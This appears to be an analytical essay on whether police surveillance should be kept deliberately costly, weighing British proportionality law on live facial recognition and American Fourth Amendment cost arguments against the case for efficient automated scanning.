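# Should police surveillance be deliberately inefficient? Proportionality, cost and facial recognition

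## How police identify people, and what proportionality and arbitrariness mean

Police surveillance means watching, following and identifying people to prevent crime or catch those who commit it. For most of its history, officers had to recognise a face, trail a suspect or ask someone for a name, so the number of officers and their hours limited how many people a force could watch, follow or identify. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for, removes most of that labour. If the need for labour once limited whom the police could watch, should a country deliberately keep some of that labour?

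A practical limit is a restraint that comes from the money, staff and time a method needs, not from any rule. Deliberate inefficiency means keeping or adding cost, delay or labour in policing on purpose, so that officers can target fewer people. Governments mostly want policing to be more efficient. In January 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said artificial intelligence would free 6 million policing hours a year, according to POST, the research office that briefs the British Parliament on science and technology. Most of the evidence on facial recognition comes from Britain, while most of the argument about cost comes from the United States, where the law has a different starting point.

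### Manual identification

Manual identification means that an officer recognises, follows or questions a person without automated matching. A sergeant might show officers a photograph of a wanted man at the start of a shift. They memorise his face, watch the places he goes and knock at his last address. If one of them sees somebody who looks like him, the officer asks for a name, looks at any documents the person has and checks the answer against police records. If the person cannot or will not say who they are, the officer may arrest them just to establish their identity at the police station.

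All of this takes officers' time, so the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of people the police look for. Ordinary surveillance cameras give limited help, because someone still has to watch the screen and recognize the face. Manual identification also depends heavily on the judgment of individual officers, who decide on the spot which passers-by to look at more closely.

### Live facial recognition, step by step

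London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016 and has considered it fully operational since January 2020. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment that upheld the Met's current rules, describes how a deployment works.

It starts with the watchlist, the set of facial images of people the police are looking for in that one deployment. Officers assemble it from existing photographs. The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that represents the facial features.

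Officers then set up cameras, usually movable ones, and film people in a public place. The software can read faces reliably only in part of the picture, which the Met calls the Zone of Recognition. It makes a template for everyone who walks through that zone, compares it with the templates on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If 30,000 people pass and the watchlist holds 10,000 images, the software makes 300 million comparisons, with no more staff than it needed for the first hundred people.

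The software reports a possible match, called an alert, only when a score exceeds the similarity threshold, a number the police set in advance. Thresholds range from 0 to 1. The Met used 0.6 until June 2024, briefly tried 0.62, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false alerts, meaning alerts that point to the wrong person, but it also misses more wanted people.

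An alert goes to specially trained officers near the camera. They compare the two images, allow for things like poor lighting, and decide whether the match is good enough to act on. The Met generally expects them to approach the person, but tells them that a stop must not follow automatically and that they should not treat an alert alone as enough to justify an arrest, a search or detention. The process therefore still ends in manual identification, with an officer asking a stranger who they are. One of the claimants in the *Thompson* case, whom the software had confused with his brother, ended this conversation by showing officers a photograph of his passport on his phone.

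The software deletes everyone else's template immediately and automatically, and it blurs their faces in the pictures that officers see. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days.

Scanning is therefore cheap, but a deployment still needs an operator at the screen, officers on the pavement and a chain of commanders. Somebody also has to apply in writing and assess the effects on privacy, equality and the local community before it can go ahead. The old practical limit has gone in the sense that the officers on the pavement have work to do only when an alert arrives, so their workload depends on the number of alerts and hardly at all on the number of faces scanned.

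### Retrospective and operator-initiated searches

British police use the same kind of matching in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, officers take an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a phone, and search for matches in a database after the event. The Home Office says in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. That database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The software returns the most similar images, a trained operator compares them by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match alongside the other evidence.

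In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a mobile app to photograph a person in front of them and immediately search for a match. South Wales Police and Gwent Police already use it. Privacy International (2026), which campaigns against excessive surveillance, reported that in November 2026 the Met announced a six-month trial with 100 officers. Big Brother Watch (2026), the civil liberties group whose director was the other claimant in *Thompson*, objected that officers could now scan people's faces without consent. The Home Office argues that the app spares people an arrest. In one of its examples, South Wales officers used it to identify a missing 15-year-old who refused to give his name.

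These forms differ in whose faces the police process. In a live deployment, police search a crowd for known people, so they have to scan everybody who walks by, nearly all of whom are of no interest to them. In a retrospective or operator-initiated search, they start with one unknown face and look for a name. Each form also saves officers a different task. The live form saves them hours of watching a street, the retrospective form saves them passing a photograph around until a colleague recognises it, and the mobile app saves them a trip to the police station. An argument for keeping one of these tasks may not work for the others. Most of the dispute has been about the live form.

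### The proportionality test

The British legal argument is based on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities in Britain to respect this right, but an authority may interfere with it if the interference is in accordance with the law and is necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety or the prevention of crime. English courts accept that live facial recognition interferes with the right even when the software discards a face almost at once, because, unlike ordinary police photography, it extracts data that uniquely identifies the person.

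Whether an interference is justified by what it achieves is the question of proportionality. British judges usually take the test from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which had nothing to do with policing: the Treasury had barred the British financial sector from dealing with an Iranian bank. A court asks:

1. whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
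2. whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim;
3. whether the authority could have used a less intrusive measure;
4. whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community, given how severe its effects are.

In the bank's case, a majority of five to four found the order disproportionate because the Treasury had singled out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. Sales and Rose (2025) quoted the same four steps in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, a case about sanctions over the war in Ukraine. They also quoted the warning that the steps overlap in practice, because the same facts tend to matter at more than one of them.

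The third step matters most for deliberate inefficiency. Officers on foot do not take biometric data from thousands of strangers, but a slower method counts as an alternative only if it can still achieve the objective. The short version of the test leaves out this qualification. Lord Reed, one of the judges in *Bank Mellat*, drew on a 1986 Canadian case, *R v Oakes*. In his wording, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out, the less intrusive measure must be one that the authority could have used "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective".

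Suppose the police want one man and know where he lives. Two officers can wait outside his door, and scanning a shopping street to find him should fail the third step. Now suppose they want to find any of several thousand wanted people who might pass through that street on a Saturday. No realistic number of officers with photographs can do this, so manual identification drops out as an alternative. The High Court reasoned this way in 2019 in *Bridges*, a challenge to South Wales Police whose judgment the National Archives publish. The claimant suggested extra cameras without facial recognition, and the judges answered that such cameras could not have shown whether anyone present was on the watchlist. (The Court of Appeal later overturned their ruling on legality, but not their conclusion on proportionality.)

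A lot therefore depends on how the police describe their aim. The Met tells its authorising officers to refuse a deployment if less intrusive methods could achieve the objective. For a crime hotspot, the objective is to support policing there by locating the people on the watchlist. It is hard to think of a manual method that would achieve that across a crowd, so defining the aim this way more or less rules out the alternatives to facial recognition.

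The word "unacceptably" in Lord Reed's wording implies that a court could accept some loss of effectiveness in exchange for less intrusion. The *Shvidler* majority's version, as it appears in Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), omits the word and requires the alternative to work "without compromising the achievement of that aim". The judges probably did not mean to change the law by dropping an adverb. Still, anyone who defends deliberate inefficiency is defending a loss of effectiveness, and would much prefer Lord Reed's wording.

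The fair balance at the fourth step does not obviously help defenders of practical limits either. The judges in *Bridges* counted the police resources saved by the technology as a benefit, so the low cost that these defenders object to weighed in favour of scanning. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, leave money out of the comparison. They set out four options for a public place (doing nothing, posting officers there, having people watch camera footage, and using facial recognition) and treat the last as the most invasive of privacy. They propose weighing only the loss of privacy against the harm that a missed suspect could do.

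Their ranking makes sense for a crowd, but it can reverse for a single person. An officer who follows someone for a week learns where they sleep and whom they meet, while the police learn nothing about a person from a scan that produces no alert, so a slower method is not always less intrusive. The proportionality test also sets only a minimum. Parliament could forbid or ration a form of surveillance that a court would find proportionate, so an argument for deliberate inefficiency that fails in court probably has to be made to Parliament.

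### Legality and arbitrariness

Article 8 also requires an interference to be in accordance with the law, a condition that comes before proportionality. Under this legality test, the power needs a basis in domestic law, and the rules on its use must be public and clear enough for people to foresee in what circumstances officers may use it. The rules need not be in a statute. Britain has no Act of Parliament specific to facial recognition, and police rely on their general common law powers, data protection and other legislation, and published policies.

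The purpose is to prevent arbitrariness, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Lord Bingham defined it in 2006 in *Gillan*, a case about stop and search under terrorism legislation. He said the public must not be vulnerable to officials who act on "any personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or for a purpose other than the one for which they hold the power. He and his colleagues thought the power met this standard, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2010 because officers could stop people on a hunch, without having to show any suspicion.

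A power can be very broad without being arbitrary in this sense. As Holgate and Farbey stressed, what counts is whether rules or principles constrain the decision or leave it to the will of whoever makes it. Lord Sumption had made the point in an earlier case with the example of a rule that obliges officials to act in every case it covers: such a rule may be disproportionate, but it does not depend on anyone's whim. This matters a good deal for facial recognition. A camera that scans everyone who walks past picks on nobody, so the scan itself is hard to call arbitrary, however many people it affects. An officer who stops one man because he looks wrong affects only that man and may well be acting arbitrarily. (Somebody still has to choose the watchlist and the street, and whim can enter there.)

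Courts consider legality first because proportionality depends on it. Without rules, each use of a power depends on what a particular officer thought, so a judge cannot say in general whether the interference is justified. A power that fails the legality test violates the right whatever its benefits, while one that passes must still be proportionate, which is a question of degree. The claimants in *Thompson* raised only legality, so their defeat did not settle whether the Met's scanning is proportionate.

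In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and usually requires police to get a judge's warrant before a search. Police conduct a search if they physically intrude on a person or their property to gather information, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, a standard from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Looking at somebody in the street has traditionally not counted as a search, so the amendment does not require police to justify it.

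People who want surveillance to stay expensive argue that the expense protects everyone, since a force that can watch only a few people has to choose them carefully. Supporters of efficient scanning reply that the expense mostly protected wanted people from being found, and that a watchlist with written criteria is fairer than an officer picking people out by eye. Others would accept the cheap technology and replace the lost practical limits with legal ones on whom the police may look for, where, and with whose permission.

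## The case for keeping surveillance costly

In the United States, the idea that expense protects people from the police gets much of its standing from a drugs case. In 2004 a task force of FBI agents and Washington police began investigating Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in the city. They watched the club, aimed a camera at its front door and tapped his phone, and in 2005 they obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove. The warrant required them to attach the tracker within ten days and in the District of Columbia, but they attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days it located the car to within 50 to 100 feet, and it sent back more than 2,000 pages of data. A jury convicted Jones, and he received a life sentence.

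An appeal court overturned Jones's conviction, and in *United States v. Jones* (2012) all nine Supreme Court justices agreed with that result. They all found, for different reasons, that the police had carried out a search. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, relied on the physical intrusion, since agents had attached a tracking device to Jones's property to gather information. Justice Alito, writing for the other four, thought it odd to give so much weight to a small object under a car and relied instead on the four weeks of tracking.

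Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". To follow a car constantly for four weeks, police would have needed a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. A GPS tracker made such surveillance easy. Because police had mostly been unable to record every journey a person made for weeks, people had been entitled to expect that police would not do so when investigating an ordinary offence.

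Justice Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five of the nine justices accepted some version of this argument. She added that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse, which she identified, quoting an earlier case, as "limited police resources and community hostility".

Still, the Court decided the case on the physical intrusion. Alito did not say how many days of tracking are too many, only that the police had crossed the line before the four-week mark. He also set aside "extraordinary offenses", for which police might have paid for a long operation even without GPS. He gave no figures for how much the cost had fallen, although his reasoning depends on it.

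### What it costs to follow one person

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to estimate these costs. (Their title comes from Alito's joke that only a very tiny constable could have hidden in a suspect's coach for weeks in the eighteenth century.) They modelled the *Jones* investigation, with federal agents secretly tracking a car at every moment through a city and its suburbs. They counted the wages, fuel and fees for each additional investigation, but not the price of equipment, which police can reuse, or the time agents spend interpreting the results.

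"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" bases its estimates on the hourly cost of an FBI agent. An agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and worked about 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. Using one agent on foot is therefore fairly cheap, but the target will probably spot or lose that agent eventually. To follow someone covertly for long, police use a "surveillance box", in which several agents spread out around the target so that they can follow in any direction and relieve one another. A box of five agents costs $250 an hour on foot, or $275 if each agent drives a car.

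A beeper is a radio transmitter that agents hide in a car, with a signal they can pick up from two to four miles away. Following it still takes one agent to drive and another to work the receiver, which costs about $105 an hour, plus four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the beeper. A Stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate a phone, also takes two agents in a car. A GPS tracker takes the same four hours to fit and remove, but the only other expense is a subscription of about $40 a month, so the total is $240 whether the tracker stays on the car for a day or four weeks. Police can also pay a phone company to locate a customer's phone, and in 2009 the companies' charges varied widely.

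The table gives Bankston and Soltani's cost estimates for 28 days of surveillance. The last column divides a budget of $1 million by each estimate to give the number of people the police could follow at once. Spread over the 672 hours in 28 days, $1 million is about $1,488 an hour, so dividing $1,488 by a method's hourly cost gives the same number.

| Method | What the police pay for | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days | People they can follow on $1 million |
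|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert following by car | five agents, five cars | $275 | $184,800 | 5 |
| Covert following on foot | five agents | $250 | $168,000 | 5 |
| Beeper | two agents, one car, fitting | $105 | $70,760 | 14 |
| Stingray | two agents, one car | $105 | $70,560 | 14 |
| Phone company (T-Mobile) | daily fee | $4.17 | $2,800 | 357 |
| Phone company (AT&T) | activation and daily fee | $1.19 | $800 | 1,250 |
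| GPS tracker | fitting and subscription | $0.36 | $240 | 4,166 |
| Phone company (Sprint) | monthly fee | $0.04 | $30 | 33,333 |

The beeper nearly triples the number of people the police can follow, because it reduces the team from five to two. The GPS tracker multiplies it by about 800, because nobody has to be on duty.

After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said it had to switch off, or get warrants for, some 3,000 GPS devices. Bankston and Soltani calculated that covertly following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI had. The real shortfall is larger because agents can't work around the clock. At 50 hours a week each, it takes about 17 agents to keep five on duty at all times, so the entire FBI could follow roughly 820 people if it did nothing else.

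The figures for GPS probably overstate how much surveillance it makes possible. Somebody had to make sense of the 2,000 pages of data about Jones's Jeep, and a force that tracked 4,166 cars would collect more than it could read. The need for human readers preserves part of the old practical limit on surveillance until software can do the reading.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb for American courts from these estimates. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and counts as a search, so police will usually need a warrant. They built on the law professor Orin Kerr's theory that judges strengthen or weaken Fourth Amendment protections as technology shifts the balance between police and suspects, and proposed cost as a measure of the shift.

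The rule fits the cases. In *Knotts* (1983) the Court allowed police to follow a beeper along public roads without a warrant, and over four weeks using a beeper is only about 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars. A GPS tracker is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. These figures are good evidence that cost matters but hardly any evidence for a threshold of ten, because any threshold between 3 and 290 would have sorted the cases the same way. Bankston and Soltani admit that the choice is "somewhat arbitrary" but answer that a court can at least check it.

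The cost comparison has an advantage over the test the courts use now, because it relies on wages and invoices instead of people's expectations of privacy. Alito conceded that technology changes those expectations, and that people may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable. If the law protects only what people expect to be private, police could reduce its protection just by using a new device until everyone got used to it. Few people know what the police can do anyway, so their expectations are mostly guesses.

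The rule would also be much stricter than Alito's opinion. A GPS tracker costs about the same however long it stays on the car, so the saving grows by the hour. On the figures above, it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours, and ten times cheaper than five cars after about nine. Alito thought "relatively short-term monitoring" on public streets acceptable, and it is hard to believe he meant less than a day.

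American courts had mostly resisted the idea that efficiency could be a constitutional problem. In *Knotts* the Court said that it had never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Rushin (2011), in *The Judicial Response to Mass Police Surveillance*, writes that judges allowed technology that helps police do legitimate work faster, such as tracking devices, but objected to technology that gives police a new sense, such as a heat sensor that can detect what is happening inside a house. He thought this approach probably made the warrantless use of licence-plate readers and of cameras with facial recognition constitutional, since an officer in the street can see a number plate or a face. He wanted judges to regulate the efficiency itself instead.

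In a 2007 GPS case, the judge Richard Posner allowed police to track one suspect but left open whether they could track everybody. He doubted that mass tracking would be merely "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". Bankston and Soltani reply that the saving is what makes mass tracking objectionable. Nobody needed a constitutional rule against ten million officers because no government could have paid them. They say they welcome better policing and object only to a sudden, radical increase in police power without new legal limits.

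The tenfold rule would matter less in Britain because it tests only whether police have done something that needs legal justification, and English courts already accept that live facial recognition needs it.

### How cost limits the police

If a police force has no tracker available and can follow only five people at a time, a detective who wants to follow a man for a month has to persuade a superior that this man matters more than someone already on the list. The superior then has to compare the two. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) counts this ranking among the benefits of inefficient surveillance. No rule is needed against following people out of curiosity, because doing so would use up one of the five places.

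Following a man around the clock takes about 17 agents, who all learn who he is and can guess why the police are interested in him. If the reason is bad, any of them can object, complain to a superior or talk to a journalist. Two agents can fit a GPS tracker in an hour, and one officer alone can search a database, so fewer people are in a position to object.

There is some evidence that surveillance is open to abuse when one officer can do it alone. In *The Digital Panopticon*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fox (2026) points out that American authorities have investigated and prosecuted officers who used location databases to stalk former partners and watch personal rivals. These officers would have struggled to recruit 16 colleagues to help. It is less certain that needing a large team restrains abuse ordered from the top. Agents who work together are often loyal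 to one another and to the force, and some states have found enough staff to carry out mass surveillance by hand.

A large operation is also easier to notice. The longer agents follow a man on foot, the more likely he is to recognise one of them, and his neighbours may wonder about the strangers in parked cars. People who find out can protest, which is the "community hostility" that Sotomayor had in mind. They would not notice a tracker under a car. A live facial recognition deployment is much more visible than a tracker, but nobody in the street can tell that police have run a retrospective search on a face.

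Cheap recording also weakens the ranking in a way that hourly costs do not capture. Police who follow people in person must choose them beforehand. Rushin distinguishes two uses of licence-plate readers, some of which can photograph 1,800 plates a minute. Police can compare each plate with a list of wanted cars and discard those that do not match, or they can store the time and place of every car that passes. If they store everything, they can look up the past movements of someone nobody suspected at the time, without ever having to decide whether that person was worth following.

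The Met's live facial recognition resembles the first of these uses, but police mostly no longer rank the people they look for. When they can watch only five people, they must drop one to add another, whereas adding a face to a watchlist of 10,000 costs almost nothing.

### Cost as an unwritten right

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, gave the argument a theoretical basis. He starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's account of rights, in which a person has a right to be left alone when others have a duty not to interfere. Surden observes that legal duties are not the only things that can stop interference. If interfering is too expensive or difficult to do regularly, the person is in much the same position as if a law prohibited it. He calls this kind of protection a structural right.

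Surden's example is American court records, which are public and some of which contain social security numbers and bank details. When the records existed only on paper, a snooper had to visit the office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages, so in practice the details stayed private. People lost that protection when courts put searchable records online, although no legislature had repealed anything. Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the abolition of a privacy law, except that nobody debated it or voted on it.

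In some ways a structural right is stronger than a legal one. Police enforce a speed limit by punishing the drivers they catch, whereas a car with a top speed of 100 miles an hour can't be driven any faster. High costs work more like the car's top speed, because they limit surveillance without a victim having to discover it, find a lawyer and convince a judge. Fox complains that the audit logs in police databases have the same weakness as legal rights, since they record misuse after it has happened. But a law stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a new invention can remove a structural right, and tends to do so suddenly.

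Surden also concludes that people who ask for new limits on a cheap technology can fairly present themselves as defending a right they already had, which is usually easier than winning a new one. But many costs have disappeared that hardly anyone wants back, such as the hours clerks once spent comparing fingerprint cards by hand. The old expense amounted to a right only if it stopped something people had reason to object to. Surden accepts that whether it did is a question of policy, which his theory helps legislators notice but does not answer.

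### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

Surden, like Bankston and Soltani, describes what people lose when surveillance costs fall. Hartzog and colleagues argue that when a government automates one stage of law enforcement, it should deliberately preserve or add inefficiency at another, along with room for human judgment. They identify three stages: surveillance, which detects a possible offence; analysis, which establishes who did it and whether they are guilty; and action, such as a fine or imprisonment.

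One of their reasons is that legislators wrote most laws assuming that police would enforce them only some of the time. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets on an ordinary one-hour commute. The route had at most two police cars on any day and often none. The number is high partly because of the experiment's design, since a sensible programmer would merge many of those tickets into one. But the result shows that a speed limit people tolerate under occasional enforcement could become unbearable under constant enforcement, even if the law stayed the same.

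Modesto, California, and Iowa City are two examples of how a city can preserve inefficiency. In Modesto, cameras photographed cars that seemed to have run a red light, and a police officer reviewed about 40 cases each morning. This took him several hours, and he rejected around a fifth of the cases. Iowa City drafted a stricter ordinance that banned automated enforcement of traffic laws unless an officer was at the scene, saw the violation and personally issued the ticket on the spot.

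In Modesto, the officer limited the number of fines but not the number of cars that the cameras photographed. Under the Iowa City ordinance, the number of officers on the street also limited how many violations the city could detect, as it had before there were cameras. Live facial recognition in Britain is close to Modesto's arrangement, since the officers' labour limits how many people they stop but not how many faces they scan. An Iowa City rule for facial recognition would presumably require an officer to recognise the passer-by without the software's help, which would leave little reason to buy the cameras.

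Hartzog and colleagues say that the inefficiency should be proportional to the automation, but they don't say how to measure either, and they leave the details to each context. The principle can therefore justify anything from present British practice to a near-ban. They also point to a weakness in the Modesto arrangement. People tend to trust a computer's suggestion even when they suspect that the computer is malfunctioning, so a human check may add work without adding much judgment. They concede that the discretion they want to preserve has its own problems, including police officers' stereotypes.

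They also suggest letting the public help make surveillance inefficient. If people may lawfully encrypt their messages or, in some settings, wear masks that defeat facial recognition, police have to spend more to watch them. But people with a reason to avoid the police will take the most trouble to use these protections, so allowing them may raise the cost of finding wanted people more than it raises the cost of scanning everyone.

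Fox makes the boldest claim, that the US Constitution was "specifically designed to limit governmental efficiency to preserve liberty". He was answering Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who had defended the company Flock's licence-plate cameras by arguing that people commit fewer crimes when they expect to be caught. Fox asks how Lehman would feel about a police camera aimed at his own front door, which would deter burglars but also record when he goes out, what he has delivered and when his children leave for school. He argues that a government that wanted to prevent all crime would have to lock everyone up, and that a free society accepts some risk instead.

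The constitutional claim is partly right. The Constitution does make it slow and awkward for the government to act, by requiring both chambers of Congress to agree to a law and usually a judge to approve a search. But these rules require the government to get someone else's consent, and Fox offers no history to support the further claim that the police should have worse tools.

The legislation he recommends is more interesting. Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman, has introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using automated surveillance systems such as Flock's, and to stop states and cities from spending federal money on surveillance technology. The second part is a form of deliberate inefficiency that a legislature could enact. Cities could still put up cameras, but they would have to find the money themselves, and their councils would have to decide whether the cameras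 were worth more than whatever else that money could buy.

### What a high price also prevents

One objection is that high costs stop good surveillance as well as bad. A force that can afford to follow only five people has to ignore a sixth, who may be planning a murder. High costs would also be more likely to stop a small-town force from tracking a rapist than to stop a rich national agency from tracking its government's critics.

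In *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, Simmons (2013) argues that criminal justice is better thought of as an industry than as a contest in which the public loses whatever the police gain. In an industry, a cheaper way to produce the same thing can leave everybody better off. If police can find a kidnapper for $240 when it used to cost $184,800, it is hard to see who has lost.

Surden grants that structural constraints block harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. He therefore proposes a principle of "least constraint". When technology removes a cost, legislators should prohibit the objectionable activities it makes possible and allow the rest. This seems sensible, but it is an argument for replacing cost with law. The tenfold rule does much the same, because it only requires the police to get a warrant. The agents in *Jones* had one, and they could have tracked the Jeep lawfully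 for almost nothing if they had installed the tracker within the time and area the warrant allowed.

Defenders of keeping surveillance costly have a better reply to the principle of least constraint than the one they usually give. To apply that principle, legislators must know beforehand which uses of a technology will be harmful. With a new form of surveillance they often do not know, and the harmful uses may be secret. High costs limit how many people the police can follow, and that limit works without such knowledge. If a force can follow only five people a month, it can wrongly follow at most five, whatever its motives and however badly anyone drafted the rules. The limit also prevents useful surveillance, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much that surveillance would achieve and how likely abuse is.

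This reply works only if what matters is the number of people under surveillance. Cost makes no difference to the person being followed, because the police learn as much about a driver's movements from a tracker as from five cars, and perhaps more. If a city required an agent to sit idle in front of a screen for every GPS tracker in use, each tracker would cost about $50 an hour. It would no longer be ten times cheaper than a beeper, so the rule would not apply, but the driver would have no more privacy than before. The requirement sounds absurd, but it would protect several thousand other people, because $1 million would pay for following 29 people instead of 4,166.

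### Ten times cheaper than what

The tenfold rule also needs a baseline. Bankston and Soltani use the previous generation of technology, so they compare GPS with beepers rather than with the methods of 1791, when the Fourth Amendment took effect. They put phone tracking in the same generation as GPS, so police cannot defend it by showing that it costs about as much as GPS. But someone has to decide where one generation ends and the next begins, and that decision will often settle the case.

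The baseline also shifts as courts and police get used to each new technique. Suppose that following someone costs $275 an hour, and a new technique reduces this to $55. That is a fivefold saving, so it does not count as a search. The next technique costs $11 and the one after that $2.20, each a fifth of the previous cost. The cost has now fallen 125-fold without the rule ever applying. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes a similar failing in legislators, who tend to act against large, sudden invasions of privacy and neglect small ones, such as those from cameras and sensors in doorbells, glasses and watches. Each of these reduces the cost of surveillance by a smaller amount, so a test that looks for big drops in cost will tend to miss them too.

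A court could avoid the drift by always comparing the cost of a technique with the cost of having a team of officers follow someone, which is mostly wages and so rarely falls. But this test would be much stricter. Nearly every useful device would eventually fail it, and police would need warrants for things people now regard as routine.

Live facial recognition raises a further difficulty, because it is unclear what the police are paying for. If they are paying to check each passer-by against 10,000 photographs, no officer could do that, and the rule applies easily. If they are paying to arrest wanted people, the cost of the whole deployment should be compared with the cost of detectives knocking on doors, and the saving might be well under tenfold. Bankston and Soltani suggest that any technology for tracking the whole population would meet their test, because the cost per person approaches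 zero as the number of people grows. This is true of the cost per face scanned but not of the cost per arrest.

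## The case for efficient automated scanning

People who favour efficient scanning worry about crimes that go unpunished. American police make an arrest and refer someone for prosecution in fewer than half of the violent crimes they hear about, and in under a fifth of the property crimes. Many victims never report the crime. In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, a 2021 essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the law professor Jane Bambauer estimated that an offender has about a 20 percent chance of prosecution for a violent crime and a 7 percent chance for a property crime. Bambauer called this "haphazard enforcement: occasional and harsh".

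### A trade between surveillance and punishment

Bambauer describes a trade-off among crime, punishment and surveillance. If nothing else changes, a country can reduce one of them only by accepting more of another. A country that wants shorter sentences without more crime therefore has to catch more offenders, which takes more surveillance.

She starts from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, in which crime depends on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. Politicians found it easier to lengthen sentences than to catch more people. By Bambauer's figures, someone who punches another person in the nose would probably get less than six months in Britain or France and about three years in the United States. (The American figure comes from the federal courts, which try few ordinary assaults, so it may exaggerate the gap.)

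She therefore proposes that legislators abolish minor offences and cap the sentences for most others, and that reformers in return accept tools such as facial recognition. She thinks a ban on the technology would be a "Pyrrhic victory", because police would still catch few people and courts would still punish them harshly.

The bargain does not by itself reduce the total time people spend in prison. Suppose 100 people each commit an assault, and the police catch 20, who each serve 36 months, or 720 months in total. If the police catch 40 and each serves 18 months, the total is still 720 months, but twice as many people have been to prison. In the simplest version of Becker's model, deterrence is also unchanged, because it equals the probability of being caught multiplied by the sentence. The total falls only if a higher chance of arrest deters people more than a longer sentence does. Then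 either fewer people commit assaults or legislators can cut sentences by more than half.

It is also hard to see who could enforce such a bargain. A city can buy cameras this year, but shorter sentences require legislation that may never pass. Bambauer admits she does not know how to get there from current law, under which the US Constitution restricts surveillance a good deal but the length of sentences hardly at all. If cities install the cameras first and penalties stay the same, the result could resemble the speeding experiment by Hartzog and colleagues.

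### Whether certainty deters more than severity

Criminologists mostly agree that more certain enforcement deters crime better than harsher punishment. Bambauer cites reviews by Daniel Nagin, Aaron Chalfin and others, who found that crime responds strongly to the probability of enforcement but not consistently to the severity of punishment. Adding years to a sentence soon has very little further effect. Fox, who opposes licence-plate cameras, also accepts the principle.

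But if long sentences barely deter anyone, legislators could shorten them now, without any new surveillance. Bambauer answers that long sentences also reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up. More detection would have to make up for the crimes they would commit if free. She does not estimate the number of those crimes, so it is unclear how much surveillance the bargain requires.

Much of the research on certainty also measures what happens when a city employs more police officers or sends them to different places. That is good evidence for hiring officers but weaker evidence for cameras, which can't step in and which deter only people who know about them and expect the police to act on the recordings.

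Lehman's *In Defense of Flock* (*The Atlantic*, August 2026) argues that offenders do notice. He quotes Jarico Anderson, a San Francisco rapper with a criminal record, who says crime in the city is "over with" because cameras alert the police as soon as a car with stolen plates drives past. Lehman argues that cameras reduce crime by helping police lock up offenders and by making others expect arrest, and that they can therefore make criminal justice "both fairer and less punitive". He says this is "probably" true in practice.

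*Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a reply from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, is the most careful check on that "probably". It re-examines the studies Lehman cites, including one from 2013 that comes close to directly comparing manual and automated identification. Some officers patrolled with plate readers, while others did the same kind of patrol but checked plates by hand. In the following weeks, drug crime fell where officers had used the readers but rose on the routes with manual checks, so it may have moved. Car thefts and crimes against people fell after the manual patrols but not after the automated ones. The readers were an early generation, and the trial was small.

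The later studies are not much more encouraging. In Buffalo, violent crime fell after police set up roadblocks with cameras, but it rose in an analysis that adjusted for seasonal patterns. In Charlotte, police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the types of cases. Crime fell in Atlantic City, but the city had started another anti-crime programme the same month the cameras went live.

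A working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, which appeared within a week of Lehman's article, has a better design. It compares 216 places that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with 3,108 that had none. Car thefts fell by 11 percent in the places with cameras, and other property crime did not change measurably. This is probably the best evidence for Lehman's side, but it supports a fairly narrow claim about stolen cars.

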